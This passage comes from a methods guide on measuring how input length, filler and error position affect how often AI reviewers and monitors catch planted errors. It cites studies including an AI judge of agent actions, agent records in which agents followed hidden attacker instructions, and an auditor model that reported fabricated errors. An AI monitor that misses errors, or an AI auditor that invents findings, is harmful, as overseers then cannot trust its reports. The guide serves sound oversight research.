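| One step away, names listed | 99% | 93% | 1.7 |
| Two steps away, names listed | 96% | 87% | 1.3 |

Listing the names shrank the fall in accuracy from 28 points to 6 for one-step questions and from 31 to 9 for two-step questions. In log-odds, however, the falls were about as large as before, so the extra text had a similar effect in both cases, and the smaller falls in points were mostly due to the high starting scores. When the sentence's wording was repeated, accuracy did not fall from its starting 98%, although a drop of 1.4 in log-odds would have taken it to about 92%. The shared wording therefore seems to have removed the effect of length.

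Both models date from 2024 and were tested on answering questions, which can be done by matching words more easily than finding errors can. A more recent comparison shows that the drop in log-odds can also vary a lot between tests. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that the small model Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4.0% on NoLiMa between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, and from 85.2% to 75.4% on an ordinary question-answering test. The drops in log-odds are about 2.4 and 0.6, so the difference in starting scores doesn't explain the gap. The tests differ in more than shared wording, but the result is a reason not to assume that one drop in log-odds applies to every kind of error.

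### Errors selected for being hard to find

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) is an unusually thorough attempt to plant errors that don't stand out. It started with 623 papers accepted at a 2025 machine-learning conference. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, separately listed each paper's main claims and rewrote one or more passages to undermine each claim. The instructions ruled out typing mistakes and direct contradictions between neighbouring sentences.

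In a fresh session, the model that had written the errors then rejected changes that were invalid or looked too easy to find. In another fresh session, it searched each altered paper for the error, and Xi and colleagues discarded every error it found. They kept at most one error per paper from each model, which left 448 errors by Gemini and 265 by GPT-5.

Five models then reviewed the papers, and each could name up to ten suspect passages. GPT-5 did best. Its guesses included the planted error in 39.1% of cases, but its first guess was right in only 9.0%. The number of guesses allowed also affects how visible a length effect would be. A drop of 1 in log-odds would lower the ten-guess score from 39% to 19%, but the one-guess score only from 9% to between 3% and 4%.

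Human annotators judged six of 59 Gemini errors (10%) and two of 59 GPT-5 errors (3%) to be invalid. Most of these only restated an assumption or limitation already in the paper. The annotators saw no inconsistencies of style or structure in the altered passages, but a classifier might still have found a trace that people can't see.

All five reviewers found fewer of GPT-5's errors than of Gemini's. GPT-5 found 44.0% of Gemini's errors and 30.9% of its own, while DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 found 39.3% and 28.3%. Xi and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may write subtler errors, or that Gemini may have removed fewer of the easy ones. The filtering was uneven, since 39% of Gemini's original errors survived it and only 7% of GPT-5's did. If an experimenter used Gemini's errors in short papers and GPT-5's in long ones, GPT-5's detection rate would fall by 13 points even if length had no effect.

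### Step 1: calibrate each error on a short excerpt

As when matching inputs for difficulty, the experimenter should measure how often reviewers catch each error in a short excerpt that contains all the evidence. Guessing is a poor substitute, as *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* shows. Its best system found 71.6% of the planted errors overall, including 85.2% of the flaws in experimental design or analysis but only 47.3% of the small changes to mathematics. Someone guessing might well have expected the changes to mathematics to be easier to find, because a reader can catch them within a single equation.

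This rate depends on both how much the error stands out and how hard it is to check. To separate the two, the experimenter can give reviewers the same excerpt without the evidence. In the bus report, reviewers can't check the false 6% without seeing the table. If they still flag that sentence more often than a correct version of it, something about the sentence makes it stand out.

Each error needs several runs, preferably with several models or people. If reviewers catch an error half the time, 20 independent attempts give a detection rate with a standard error of about 11 percentage points. That is enough to sort errors into broad groups, such as those that reviewers catch more than 90%, 30–90% and less than 30% of the time. As with any screened set, the short end of the final curve should come from new runs.

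### Step 2: keep a spread of difficulty

Most of the errors should have room to become harder to find. An error that reviewers catch 80% of the time in the excerpt is a good choice, because successive drops of 1 in log-odds would lower the detection rate to 60%, 35% and 17%, which are easy to tell apart. Some very easy and very hard errors should stay in the set, since real work contains both, and a reviewer who starts to miss even obvious errors in long inputs has a serious problem.

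Discarding every error that a particular model finds easily, as Xi and colleagues did, makes the remaining set depend on that model. Suppose reviewers A and B each catch 60 of 100 errors, independently of each other. If the experimenter discards the 60 that A caught, B will still catch about 60% of the remaining 40, while A will catch none of them if it behaves the same way every time. B then looks far better than A, although they were equally good on the full set.

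In practice, the penalty is smaller because models vary between attempts. GPT-5 found 30.9% of its own errors even though it had missed all of them during filtering. The final scoring was also more lenient, because an AI judge could accept a match that the earlier text comparison had rejected. An experimenter can avoid most of the problem by choosing errors by their average detection rate across a varied panel and setting a quota for each level of difficulty instead of removing easy errors.

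### Step 3: put harmless edits in the corrected twins

An ordinary corrected twin contains the original, unedited passage, so a reviewer who reacts to signs of editing will flag the faulty copy more often than the twin. To control for this, the person or model that planted the error should also make a harmless edit at the same place in the twin. If the error replaced a sentence, for example, the harmless edit should replace it with a true sentence of similar length. Both edits should share the same number of words with the instruction, so that word matching doesn't favour the faulty copy.

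An unedited copy is also useful because it helps show how much a reviewer reacts to the editing itself. Suppose a reviewer flags 60% of passages with planted errors, 25% of passages with harmless edits and 3% of the unedited originals. Sensitivity (d′) is about 2.1 if the false-alarm rate comes from the originals, but only about 0.9 if it comes from the harmless edits. More than half of the apparent sensitivity therefore came from reacting to the editing. The experimenter should make this comparison at every length, because that reaction may grow or shrink as the input gets longer.

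Harmless edits can also reveal changes in a reviewer's output that have nothing to do with the error. Dycke and Gurevych altered 133 research papers to test AI reviewers. In some versions, they edited the paper so that its findings, conclusions or results no longer supported one another. In others, they made a comparable amount of harmless changes, such as switching between active and passive voice, converting American spelling to British, adding small language slips or moving figure captions. They compared the reviews of each altered version with the review of the original.

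None of the twelve AI reviewers reacted significantly more to faulty logic than to the harmless changes, whether measured by the score, the share of positive comments or the number of comments on soundness. Yet harmless changes alone altered the reviews considerably. Only about 27% to 57% of the distinct points in the two reviews appeared in both, depending on the reviewer. Someone comparing only the original and faulty papers might have mistaken such differences for a response to the errors. The reviewers used older models, such as GPT-4.1, and Dycke and Gurevych didn't test whether a review named the planted error. Spelling and layout changes are also a weak control for traces, because they don't resemble the edits that changed the logic.

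Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) used a similar control in *MemDoctor* when they planted errors in an AI assistant's stored memory. They ran each case once with the error and once with the sentences of the same records reordered. Of the 267 answers that became wrong after an error, 55 were chance changes or also went wrong with the reordered records, so without the control about a fifth of the apparent effects would have been misleading. Before each run, they also checked that the assistant's model could answer the question from the original records but not from the altered ones.

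For the two kinds of error that reply length revealed, *ToolHACE* matches faulty and clean versions even more closely. It keeps the reply exactly the same in both and changes the surrounding material so that the reply is correct in the clean version. In the bus report, the summary would give the rise as 6% in both versions, while the table would show 4% in the faulty version and 6% in the clean one. Nothing in the summary can then distinguish the two, but the experimenter still has to check that the edit to the table leaves no trace.

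### Step 4: test whether a blind classifier can spot the edit

A classifier can look for traces of editing that people overlook. It should see only the edited passage, without the instruction or the evidence needed to check it. *PARALLAX* (2026) ran a similar test on collections of true and false answers, using only the text of the answers. The classifier scored 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal set and 0.71 on the medical set MedHallu, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reviewer could therefore do very well on HaluEval by reacting to wording alone.

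Two comparisons help show why planted errors stand out. If the classifier can tell harmless edits from unedited originals, the editing has left a trace, because both versions are true. If it can tell planted errors from harmless edits, the errors may be plainly false, or the two kinds of edit may differ in style. With 200 passages, half of each kind, a classifier that guesses would average 50% accuracy with a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a score of 65% would be clear evidence that it can tell the two kinds apart.

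The training and test passages should come from different documents, so that labels can't be predicted from the document alone. In *AgentDrift* (2026), a collection of agent records in which some agents follow an attacker's hidden instructions, a rule that gave each test record the most common training label for its simulated environment was right 86.1% of the time. Always giving the most common label overall would have been right 55.8% of the time. Including both a faulty and a clean version of every document removes this shortcut. But the wording of the *AgentDrift* records also helped predict the label, since at least one of 26 suspicious keywords appeared in 71% of the attacked records and 24% of the harmless ones.

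A classifier trained on the experiment's own edits is more relevant to this test than ready-made detectors of AI-written text, which are a poor choice because they can react to the same edits in opposite ways. *Style as a Confound* (2026) applied several ready-made detectors to human-written academic papers before and after professional editing. After editing, the share of papers wrongly labelled as AI-written fell by 10.7 percentage points with one detector and rose by 5.8 points with another.

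Asking a model whether a passage looks odd isn't enough, because a model may be affected by an odd word without mentioning it. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replaced the word "the" with a random word, such as "scarf", while 19 models were writing answers. In every model, the words that followed became less predictable on average, a sign that the swap had affected the model. Yet the share of replies that mentioned an odd word ranged from 1% to 46%. These swaps were much cruder than a carefully planted error, and the models weren't reviewing anyone's work. An experimenter can still use the same measure of predictability, called *surprisal*, to compare planted and harmless edits. A false statement may be less predictable simply because it is false, so comparing harmless edits with the originals is again the cleaner test for traces of editing.

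If any of these tests finds a trace, the experimenter should rewrite the edits and test again. *ToolHACE*, for example, varied the tell-tale ending and added the same endings to correct replies.

### Step 5: vary the model that plants the errors

Errors planted by a single model may share a recognisable style, or be of a kind that similar models notice easily. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* warns that AI-written errors may overrepresent the mistakes that stand out to AI reviewers. Its detection rates could then overstate how often reviewers catch the errors that human experts care about most. *FRED* (2025), which trains models to find and correct false statements in financial text, used three models to insert errors so that it would depend less on the tendencies of any one of them.

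Each model that inserts errors should contribute the same share of them at every length. The simplest way is to use the same errors in the short and long inputs. The experimenter should also plot detection against length separately for each inserting model and compare the curves, especially when the reviewer belongs to the same family as one of them. If detection falls by similar amounts in log-odds for all of them, the result is less likely to depend on how one model writes errors. Including some errors written by human experts would make the comparison more informative, since AI models from different companies may still overlook the same kinds of errors.

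### Step 6: report a curve for each salience band

A single average can hide a large effect. If the three types of error in the earlier example are equally common, the average detection rate falls from 51% to 42%. This is a drop of less than 0.4 in log-odds, even though each error's log-odds fell by 1. The average also depends on the mix of errors, so the experimenter should plot the obvious, intermediate and nearly invisible errors separately, using the groups from the short excerpts. Errors that reviewers can flag without the evidence need their own curve, because detecting them doesn't show that the reviewer is still checking.

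Experimenters should report each curve as both detection rates and log-odds. The detection rate shows how many errors get through, which is what an overseer needs to know. The log-odds help show whether length affects the groups differently or the groups only started from different levels. When every error in a group is caught, or none is, the log-odds are infinite, so the experimenter should report the counts and a range of plausible values. A group with 50 catches out of 50 at both lengths is compatible with no effect of length, but also with a drop from 99% to 97%, which is a drop of about 1 in log-odds.

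## Choosing what to add to make the input longer

Suppose the false figure in the bus report sits in a three-page excerpt with the table that contradicts it, and the experimenter wants a 50-page version. The 47 added pages could be blank, or they could come from a novel, another city's bus report or the rest of the original report. The error is the same in all four versions, but reviewers may not find it equally often, so the choice of added material can change the slope of the length curve.

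### Six kinds of added material

The table runs from the least realistic material to the most.

| Added material | What it keeps the same | What else it brings in |
|---|---|---|
| Blank space, or tokens hidden from the model | The error, the evidence and every readable word | An input unlike anything the reviewer normally sees |
| Repeated or random text | The error, the evidence and the number of meaningful claims | Strange text that is easy to recognise and skip |
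| Unrelated documents | The error and the evidence, in ordinary prose | Changes of subject that show where the original text begins and ends |
| Related but sound material | The error, the evidence and the subject | More claims worth checking, and passages that resemble the error |
| Conflicting near-copies | The error and the style of the text | New contradictions, which a reviewer ought to report |
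| The real surrounding work | The error in its natural setting | More claims, more evidence and probably more errors |

A conflicting copy or a real chapter may contain evidence about the error, in which case it isn't filler. Blank and repetitive text hardly tests human reviewers, who can turn blank pages in seconds, but it can affect language models because they process it.

Two kinds of filler can add different amounts of work even if neither changes the right answer. Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025), in *Context Rot*, a report from the AI retrieval company Chroma, mention a test in which a model has to follow a fixed number of operations on a Python list. Adding operations that cancel one another out hurts performance more than adding print statements. A model can ignore a print statement, but it has to follow the extra operations to know that they cancel.

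### The dispute over length alone

Three studies have tried to isolate the effect of length by keeping a task fixed and adding filler. They tested question answering, not review, but their conflicting results show how much a conclusion about length depends on the filler.

Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, asked five models true-or-false questions that required combining two facts, such as "Samantha is younger than Julie" and "Julie is younger than Julian". They embedded the facts in inputs of about 250 to 3,000 tokens. As the inputs got longer, average accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.68. The padding was copies of the two relevant paragraphs, paragraphs from other questions of the same kind, or text from books. Accuracy fell even with the copies, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more accurate with them than with irrelevant text. Levy and colleagues expected the book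 text to be easier to ignore than the similar paragraphs, but it lowered most models' accuracy more.

These models might have failed to find the facts. To check for this in their own experiments, Du and colleagues asked the model, in a separate run, to recite the facts and the question word for word. They had put up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the two. Llama 3.1 8B recited both perfectly for 970 of 1,000 problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, yet its accuracy on the problems fell by 24.2%. Across models and tasks, they report losses of 13.9% to 85%. The recitations show that a model can find the facts when asked to copy them, but not that it does so while solving the problem.

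Du and colleagues then made the filler less and less distracting. With 30,000 blank spaces, Llama and another small model, Mistral 7B, still lost at least 7 points on every task. Moving the facts next to the question did not remove the loss, so the distance between them was not the whole cause. Finally, they masked the filler, hiding it from the model but numbering the remaining tokens as if it were still there. Both models still lost at least 7.9 points on every task, and they concluded that length alone hurts performance.

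Their results for larger models were less consistent. With 30,000 blank spaces, Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on grade-school mathematics, while GPT-4o lost 7. Claude's score on the knowledge test fell by 68 points to about 15%. Guessing among four options would average 25%, so Claude probably often failed to give a usable answer.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, reached a different conclusion about retrieval, the task of finding a stated fact in a text. In each trial, one sentence gave a code for a common noun, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to supply the code. Liu kept the input length and the position of this sentence fixed and changed only the surrounding text. With neutral text, made of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, four of the five small models kept an accuracy of about 0.97 to 1.00 up to 4,000 tokens, and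 one of the four, Qwen2.5-1.5B, did so up to 32,000. The fifth model, OLMo-2-1B, had already dropped to 0.91 at 2,048 tokens.

When Liu filled the same positions with other sentences about secret codes, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21 at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. But this drop overstates the harm from material that only looks similar. Liu drew the nouns at random from a list of 51, so some of the added sentences gave a different code for the same noun. There was no way to tell from the text which code was correct, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens with no conflicting sentences, accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00, even though the added sentences had the same format. The average number of conflicting sentences rose from 0.8 at 512 tokens to about 50 at 32,000, so this filler doesn't isolate length either.

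### How filler competes for attention

Liu explains these results with a formula for *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the tokens it has read when producing the next one. The model gives each token a score for relevance and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The share that goes to the evidence is

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(sⱼ))

Here s* is the score of the evidence, and the sum runs over the scores sⱼ of all the other tokens. Because the formula is exponential, a small difference in score makes a large difference in share.

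Suppose the evidence is a single token and every neutral token scores 12 less. Each neutral token then has e^(−12), or about 0.000006, times the weight of the evidence. Together, 30,000 of them have 0.184 times its weight, so the evidence gets 1/1.184, or 84%, of the attention. Adding one rival token with the same score as the evidence lowers that share to 1/2.184, or 46%, a larger drop than all 30,000 neutral tokens caused. But if the neutral tokens score only 8 less than the evidence, the same 30,000 tokens leave it with 9%. How much added length reduces attention to the evidence therefore depends on how far the evidence outscores ordinary text.

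Across 126,473 trials, the evidence's share of attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in Liu's measure of loss, depending on the model, while length explained 2% to 8%. This is a correlation, because Liu measured attention but did not alter it. The correlation was much weaker in inputs without rivals, where attention explained 2% to 10% of the variation.

The formula also helps show why hidden tokens are a poor control for length. They drop out of the sum, so the evidence should keep about the same share as in a short input. Yet when Liu hid neutral text from Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 46 points, while the same text left visible did not lower accuracy. The likely cause is a gap in the token numbering. The model receives one token numbered, say, 100 and the next numbered 30,000, which never happens in training. Similarly, in Du and colleagues' results, Llama lost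 50 points on coding problems with hidden tokens but 19.4 points with the same number of blank spaces, although hidden tokens should be less distracting.

Blank spaces are not a safe substitute. Liu also gave Qwen2.5-1.5B questions from MMLU with several kinds of filler:

| Filler (4,096 tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text | 57.5% |
| Neutral text, hidden from the model | 53.9% |
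| Blank spaces | 36.0% |

Blank spaces had no such effect at 2,048 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, they caused a drop of 23 points, while neutral text of the same length caused a drop of less than 2. Liu did not test visible neutral text on these questions at greater lengths, so length may still explain part of the loss that Du and colleagues measured at 30,000 tokens. The dispute is therefore closer to settled for retrieval than for reasoning.

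### Larger models and more natural filler

Liu's models had at most 3 billion parameters, except for one with 7 billion in the repeat of the masking test, and the retrieval results come from a single artificial task. Chroma's report covers 18 models, including the Claude 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 families. In it, Hong and colleagues hid a sentence about writing advice in a collection of essays, or one about search software in a collection of research papers, and asked the models a question that the sentence answered. Performance fell as they added text, and it fell faster when the sentence was less similar in meaning to the question.

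They then added near-copies that did not quite answer the question. For a question about the best writing advice from a college classmate, one near-copy gave advice from a college professor. One near-copy lowered performance and four lowered it further, with larger effects in longer inputs. Unlike Liu's rivals, these sentences left the question with only one right answer, so the larger models did confuse similar material.

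In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) measured how little related text is enough to lower a model's performance. They filled inputs of up to 128,000 tokens with a mix of a repeated sentence and encyclopedia passages on the question's topic that did not contain the answer. In one test, replacing the first 10% of the repeated text with related passages caused 58% of the performance loss that came from replacing all of it. In the model whose attention scores they measured, a token from a related passage drew about 340 times as much attention as one from the repeated sentence.

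A length curve can therefore drop sharply at whatever length the first few lookalikes enter the input. The experimenter should count the lookalikes at each length, or put the same few into every version, including the short one.

But Gao and colleagues also found that unrelated text can lower accuracy. They started with 131,000 tokens and removed only random encyclopedia passages, keeping about 26,000 tokens of related ones. Accuracy improved as the input shrank to 47,000 tokens, by about as much as when they removed related passages from a different mixture. Random encyclopedia passages are more natural than Liu's lists of numbers and may be harder to ignore. In *MUDDLE* (2026), however, adding documents on random topics barely changed GPT-5 mini's performance, while related documents of the same length lowered it slightly. These results suggest that unrelated text often has little effect,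 but an experimenter can't assume this for a new reviewer or task.

Adding irrelevant text may do some harm regardless of how much is added. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) put between 1 and 300 irrelevant tokens before a question and measured how strongly the model favoured the right answer. The harm stopped growing at about 50 tokens. If that also happens in review, comparing a bare excerpt with a padded one would give a false length effect, because one irrelevant paragraph could do as much damage as a hundred. The short version should therefore contain a paragraph or two of the same filler as the long one.

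### Why a search for errors is different

Liu's question repeats the evidence almost word for word, so the model has a phrase to match, which a reviewer looking for errors does not have. In Modarressi and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, accuracy did not fall with length when the question shared the hidden sentence's wording.

Text that doesn't affect retrieval may therefore still affect error detection. A model can ignore a page of random numbers when it is looking for a river's code, but not when it is looking for mistakes, because any of the numbers could be wrong. In the formula, an error may score only slightly higher than the correct text around it, in which case ordinary pages would take up much of the attention. None of these experiments measured that difference in scores during a search for errors.

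The lack of a known target also limits one of the remedies. Du and colleagues had Mistral copy out the relevant facts and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt, which raised its score on grade-school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7% when the original input included about 26,000 tokens of essays. A reviewer can't copy out the relevant facts until it has identified which claims to examine.

*When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) tested how well Gemini 3.0 Pro could find 180 errors planted in 60 documents. The model found 50% of them when it received one document at a time, 60% in small batches and 2.8% in large batches. The added documents contained errors that the model also had to find. The number of claims, the number of errors and the length of a complete answer all grew with the input, so the result doesn't show the effect of length alone.

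The model also reported errors that were in none of the documents, including a "telepathic squirrel". One recommended remedy is to put the documents' text directly into the prompt, which suggests that some of the text may never have reached the model. An experimenter should check this before blaming length, for example by asking the model to quote a sentence from near the end of each document.

### How filler can bias the curve in either direction

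**Filler that is too easy to skip makes reviewing long inputs look easier than it is.** A person who finds 47 pages of a novel inside a bus report will stop reading them closely. An AI reviewer may do something similar with labeled filler, like the blocks that Chen and colleagues marked as irrelevant. The reviewer then checks hardly any more text as the input grows, so the detection curve stays flat. Experimenters can test for this by planting an obvious error in the filler of a few extra inputs. If reviewers miss it but catch the same kind of error in the host text, they are probably skipping the filler.

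Easy filler is still useful for testing a best case. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a study of how AI models answer legal questions, used irrelevant sentences for this purpose. If detection falls even in the best case, that is a bad sign for real work, where the reviewer has more to check. But if detection stays the same, the experimenter has learned little about real work.

**Unusual filler can make reviewing long inputs look hard.** The blank spaces that lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 23 points are one example. Filler can also change the task. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared results for the same mathematics problem placed in the middle and at the end of 64,000 tokens. With neutral prose as filler, the model MiMo-v2-Flash did about equally well in both places, but with other problems and their worked solutions as filler,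 it scored 96% at the end and 8% in the middle.

Four newer models mostly handled worked solutions better, but they still lost 16 to 56 points when the filler consisted of unanswered problems. Zhang, Huang and colleagues accept that this could be partly because it is unclear which of the dozens of open questions the model should answer. In the first five models they tested, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to one of the filler problems. A similar check works for review. If most of a reviewer's reports on long inputs concern the filler, the filler is competing with the planted error, and the experimenter should find out whether those reports are correct.

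Filler may also change how readily a reviewer calls a report unsound. As inputs got longer, some of the models Levy and colleagues tested increasingly answered "false", although half the statements were true. A similar drift towards calling reports unsound would raise the detection rate without making the reviewer better at telling faulty reports from sound ones. The corrected twin needs the same filler as the faulty copy so that the drift shows up as a rise in false alarms.

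**Joins between documents can show the reviewer where to look.** If an experimenter puts a five-page bus report between a water company's accounts and a school prospectus, a reviewer can guess that the bus report is the part that matters. Joins are less of a problem when every document counts towards the score, as in Domhan and Zhu's five-document groups. Otherwise, the experimenter can cut the filler into documents of about the same length as the host, so that no boundary stands out. The experimenter can instead scatter irrelevant sentences among the relevant ones, which *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* also tested. That removes the large joins but creates many small ones and makes the text unnatural.

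The effect of joins on AI reviewers is hard to predict. In Hong and colleagues' tests with a hidden sentence, all 18 models did better on average when the sentences of the surrounding text were in random order. The researchers had expected the hidden sentence to stand out in coherent essays, because it would interrupt the argument. Levy and colleagues also found that continuous prose from books lowered performance more than separate paragraphs from similar questions. Coherent prose may be harder for models to ignore. Joining many short documents could therefore produce a flatter curve than using one long document, even if the reviewer never notices a join.

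### What the real surrounding work adds

Using the rest of the original document to lengthen the input avoids artificial joins and keeps the style and subject right, but the added text can also help the reviewer. *StepShield* (2026) tested an AI judge that watches for harmful actions by agents. The judge caught 58% of them when it saw only the current step, 62% when it also saw the previous five steps, and 60% when it saw all the earlier steps. The differences are small, but the pattern makes sense if nearby steps explain an action and much earlier ones mostly add text. The detection rate for real records can therefore rise before it falls as the input gets longer.

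Adding real material can also make the task harder. In *WitnessGym* (2026), coding agents had to write a test that exposed a bug. One experiment used 400 cases with the same type of bug, a reversed condition, and varied how much code was involved in running the faulty part. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeded in 80% of the shortest cases and 52% of the longest. The longer cases also required the agent to reconstruct more intermediate states and dependencies, so the 28-point fall includes the effect of that extra work.

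Shortening a long document instead of padding a short one doesn't avoid the problem. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that careless cutting also removes text the reader needs.

### The recommended comparison

The best design puts the same error at the same position in inputs of the same length, with at least two kinds of filler. One should be real work from the same source, such as other chapters of the bus report or other steps from the same agent run. The other should be ordinary prose on another subject, such as a water company's annual report. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) made this type of comparison in question answering. It replaced the passages most closely related to the question with less related ones from the same collection, while keeping the number and length of the passages nearly constant. The model recovered some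 of the answers it had lost, and length could not explain that recovery.

Levy and colleagues' rules for filler are a good starting point. The filler should not contradict the relevant passages or interfere with reasoning about them, each paragraph should make sense on its own, and the experimenter should control where the relevant passages go. For review tasks, the filler also has to be free of known errors, and someone should check it for passages that repeat or refute the planted error. Hong and colleagues similarly searched their essays for other possible answers before hiding the sentence. The two kinds of filler should contain roughly the same number of claims, since otherwise the real chapters may be harder only because they give the reviewer more to check.

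The filler in each shorter version should be part of the filler in the longer one, so that lengthening the input only adds text. Each error should also be tested with at least two different samples of each kind of filler, because a single chapter used as filler may contain text that looks unusually similar to the error.

Suppose reviewers find 80% of the errors in the short version. The table gives some possible results for the long versions.

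| Unrelated filler | Real work | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 50% | Something in the real work, such as similar passages, causes most of the fall |
| 50% | 50% | Added text of either kind lowers detection, or both kinds add too many claims to check |
| 50% | 78% | The unrelated text disturbs the reviewer, or the real work contains helpful evidence |
| 78% | 78% | Length has little effect on these errors, at least up to this length |

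An experimenter who added only unrelated filler could not tell the first result from the last, and would wrongly expect the reviewer to cope with long reports. The first two results would look the same if the experimenter added only real work. If each version contains 100 errors and different people review the two versions, the standard error of the difference between 78% and 50% is about 6.5 points. A 28-point gap would be clear, but a 10-point gap could easily be chance.

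Conflicting near-copies belong in a separate test because they add a second error to the input. If another chapter of the bus report gives the rise in passengers as 5%, for example, the reviewer should report the contradiction. That test can show whether a reviewer notices that two passages disagree and works out which is wrong. An experimenter who can use only one kind of filler should choose real work if the purpose is to predict how oversight will perform, but the resulting curve will not isolate the effect of length.

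## Separating the position of the error from the length of the input

An experimenter who adds 47 pages of filler to the three-page excerpt from the bus report has to decide where to put them. If the filler goes before the excerpt, the false figure moves from page 2 to page 49. If it goes after the excerpt, the figure stays on page 2, but the reviewer has 47 more pages to read afterwards. Both versions have 50 pages and the same error, but reviewers may find the error much more often in one than in the other.

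### Why length and position can't vary independently

Let B be the amount of text before the error and A the amount after it. Ignoring the error itself, the total length is

L = B + A

Any two of these quantities determine the third, so lengthening an input must change the error's distance from the start, its distance from the end, or both. "The effect of length at a fixed position" therefore has no single meaning. The table starts with an error at the midpoint of a 2,000-token input and shows three ways to extend the input to 32,000 tokens.

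| Where the filler goes | Tokens before the error | Tokens after the error | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filler | 1,000 | 1,000 | Starting point |
| In front only | 31,000 | 1,000 | The effect of more text before the error |
| Behind only | 1,000 | 31,000 | The effect of more text after the error |
| Half on each side | 16,000 | 16,000 | Both effects together |

The last version keeps the error exactly halfway through, which looks like holding position constant. But both distances are now 16 times as long.

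Where the filler goes can change the result a great deal. Suppose every 1,000 tokens before the error lower the log-odds of detection by 0.02, and every 1,000 tokens after it lower them by 0.1. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the short input, then after 30,000 tokens of filler are added they catch 69% with all of it in front of the error, 40% with half on each side and 17% with all of it behind. Regression doesn't remove the problem, because the coefficient for length measures the effect of text after the error if the analyst controls for distance from the start, and the effect of text before it if the analyst controls for distance from the end.

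The distances from the error to the start and end of the input also matter for different reasons. A person who notes errors while reading may be tired by page 49, but pages after an error can't affect whether the reader noticed it the first time. An AI model usually processes the whole input before it replies, so later text could matter more for it.

### A test that varied both

In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how length and position affect reward models, which score AI responses to guide training. They took 100 instructions and had Gemini 2.5 write responses to each at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They inserted a false or harmful passage into one copy of a response, and a similar but correct or harmless passage at the same place in another. GPT-4o wrote the factual passages to fit the surrounding text, while the harmful ones came from a fixed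 set. The reward model had to prefer the correct or harmless copy in each of 7,200 pairs.

Huang and colleagues ran the test on two models. GPT-4o, which gives its judgement as text, was relatively accurate on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens but generally got worse as they grew longer, and it did worst when the error was in the middle. A small classifier from Skywork, which gives each response a numerical score, was less affected by length but was more accurate when the error came near the end. Huang and colleagues suggest that this effect of position comes from the classifier's training, because the pairs of texts that such classifiers learn from begin with the same instruction and differ only later.

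The classifier's result also suggests that, for this model, an error's relative position may matter more than its distance in tokens from the end of the response. With errors spread evenly, that distance averages about 500 tokens in the shortest responses and about 4,000 in the longest. If every token after the error lowered accuracy, average accuracy should have fallen as responses got longer, but it did not. The effect of distance might still appear beyond 8,000 tokens.

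The number of inserted errors rose from one in the shortest responses to eight in the longest, which complicates the comparison between lengths. Each error seems to have its own pair, because the total of 7,200 pairs equals 100 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) × 2. Putting all of a response's errors into one pair would give only 1,600 pairs. It would also give the model eight chances to notice an error in the longest responses, and those pairs would have no single error position. With separate pairs, the shortest length has 100 pairs for each kind of error and the longest has 800. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard errors are 4 and 1.4 points, but the second is too small because it treats the eight pairs from each response as independent.

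A more serious problem is that Gemini wrote new responses at each length instead of adding text to the shorter ones. An 8,000-token response makes different claims from the 1,000-token one, and GPT-4o's false facts also differ because they had to fit the surrounding text. GPT-4o's decline may therefore reflect differences in the text and the errors as well as length. Comparing error positions within one length is safer because the rest of the response can stay the same.

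Comparing two responses in a single prompt also changes where an error falls in the input. In the benchmark's main results, GPT-4o chose among several responses at once. If it did the same here, an error at the end of the first 8,000-token response was in the middle of the model's input.

### Position in financial documents

He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, tested nine models on one document at a time. Their benchmark contains 4,123 planted errors in 973 financial documents, most of them Chinese, including research reports, tenders and contracts. They divided each document into three parts and scored the models separately on the errors in each part. The table shows the scores for four models and the average for all nine.

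| Model | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0 | 9.2 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.7 | 13.1 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning switched off | 9.3 | 12.0 | 16.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1.6 | 11.1 | 3.6 |
| Average of nine models | 7.1 | 6.5 | 10.4 |

Errors at the end were the easiest for seven of the nine models, and errors in the middle were the hardest on average. But the gap between the beginning and the middle is small, and GPT-3.5-turbo did best in the middle. The paper doesn't name the metric behind these scores, which are far below the models' overall results, so they are useful only for comparing positions.

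He and colleagues liken the pattern to the primacy and recency effects in psychology, in which people remember the first and last items of a list best. However, their thirds group together errors at very different distances from the end of the input. An error in the last third of a 600-word notice is at most 200 words from the end, whereas one in the last third of a 15,000-word contract can be 5,000 words away.

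Some of the errors also have two positions, because He and colleagues made the test harder by creating some contradictions between distant paragraphs, such as the first and the last. A reviewer could notice such an error at either place. An experimenter should record the positions of both the error and the evidence, and keep the distance between them fixed while varying B and A.

### How scoring changes the effect of position

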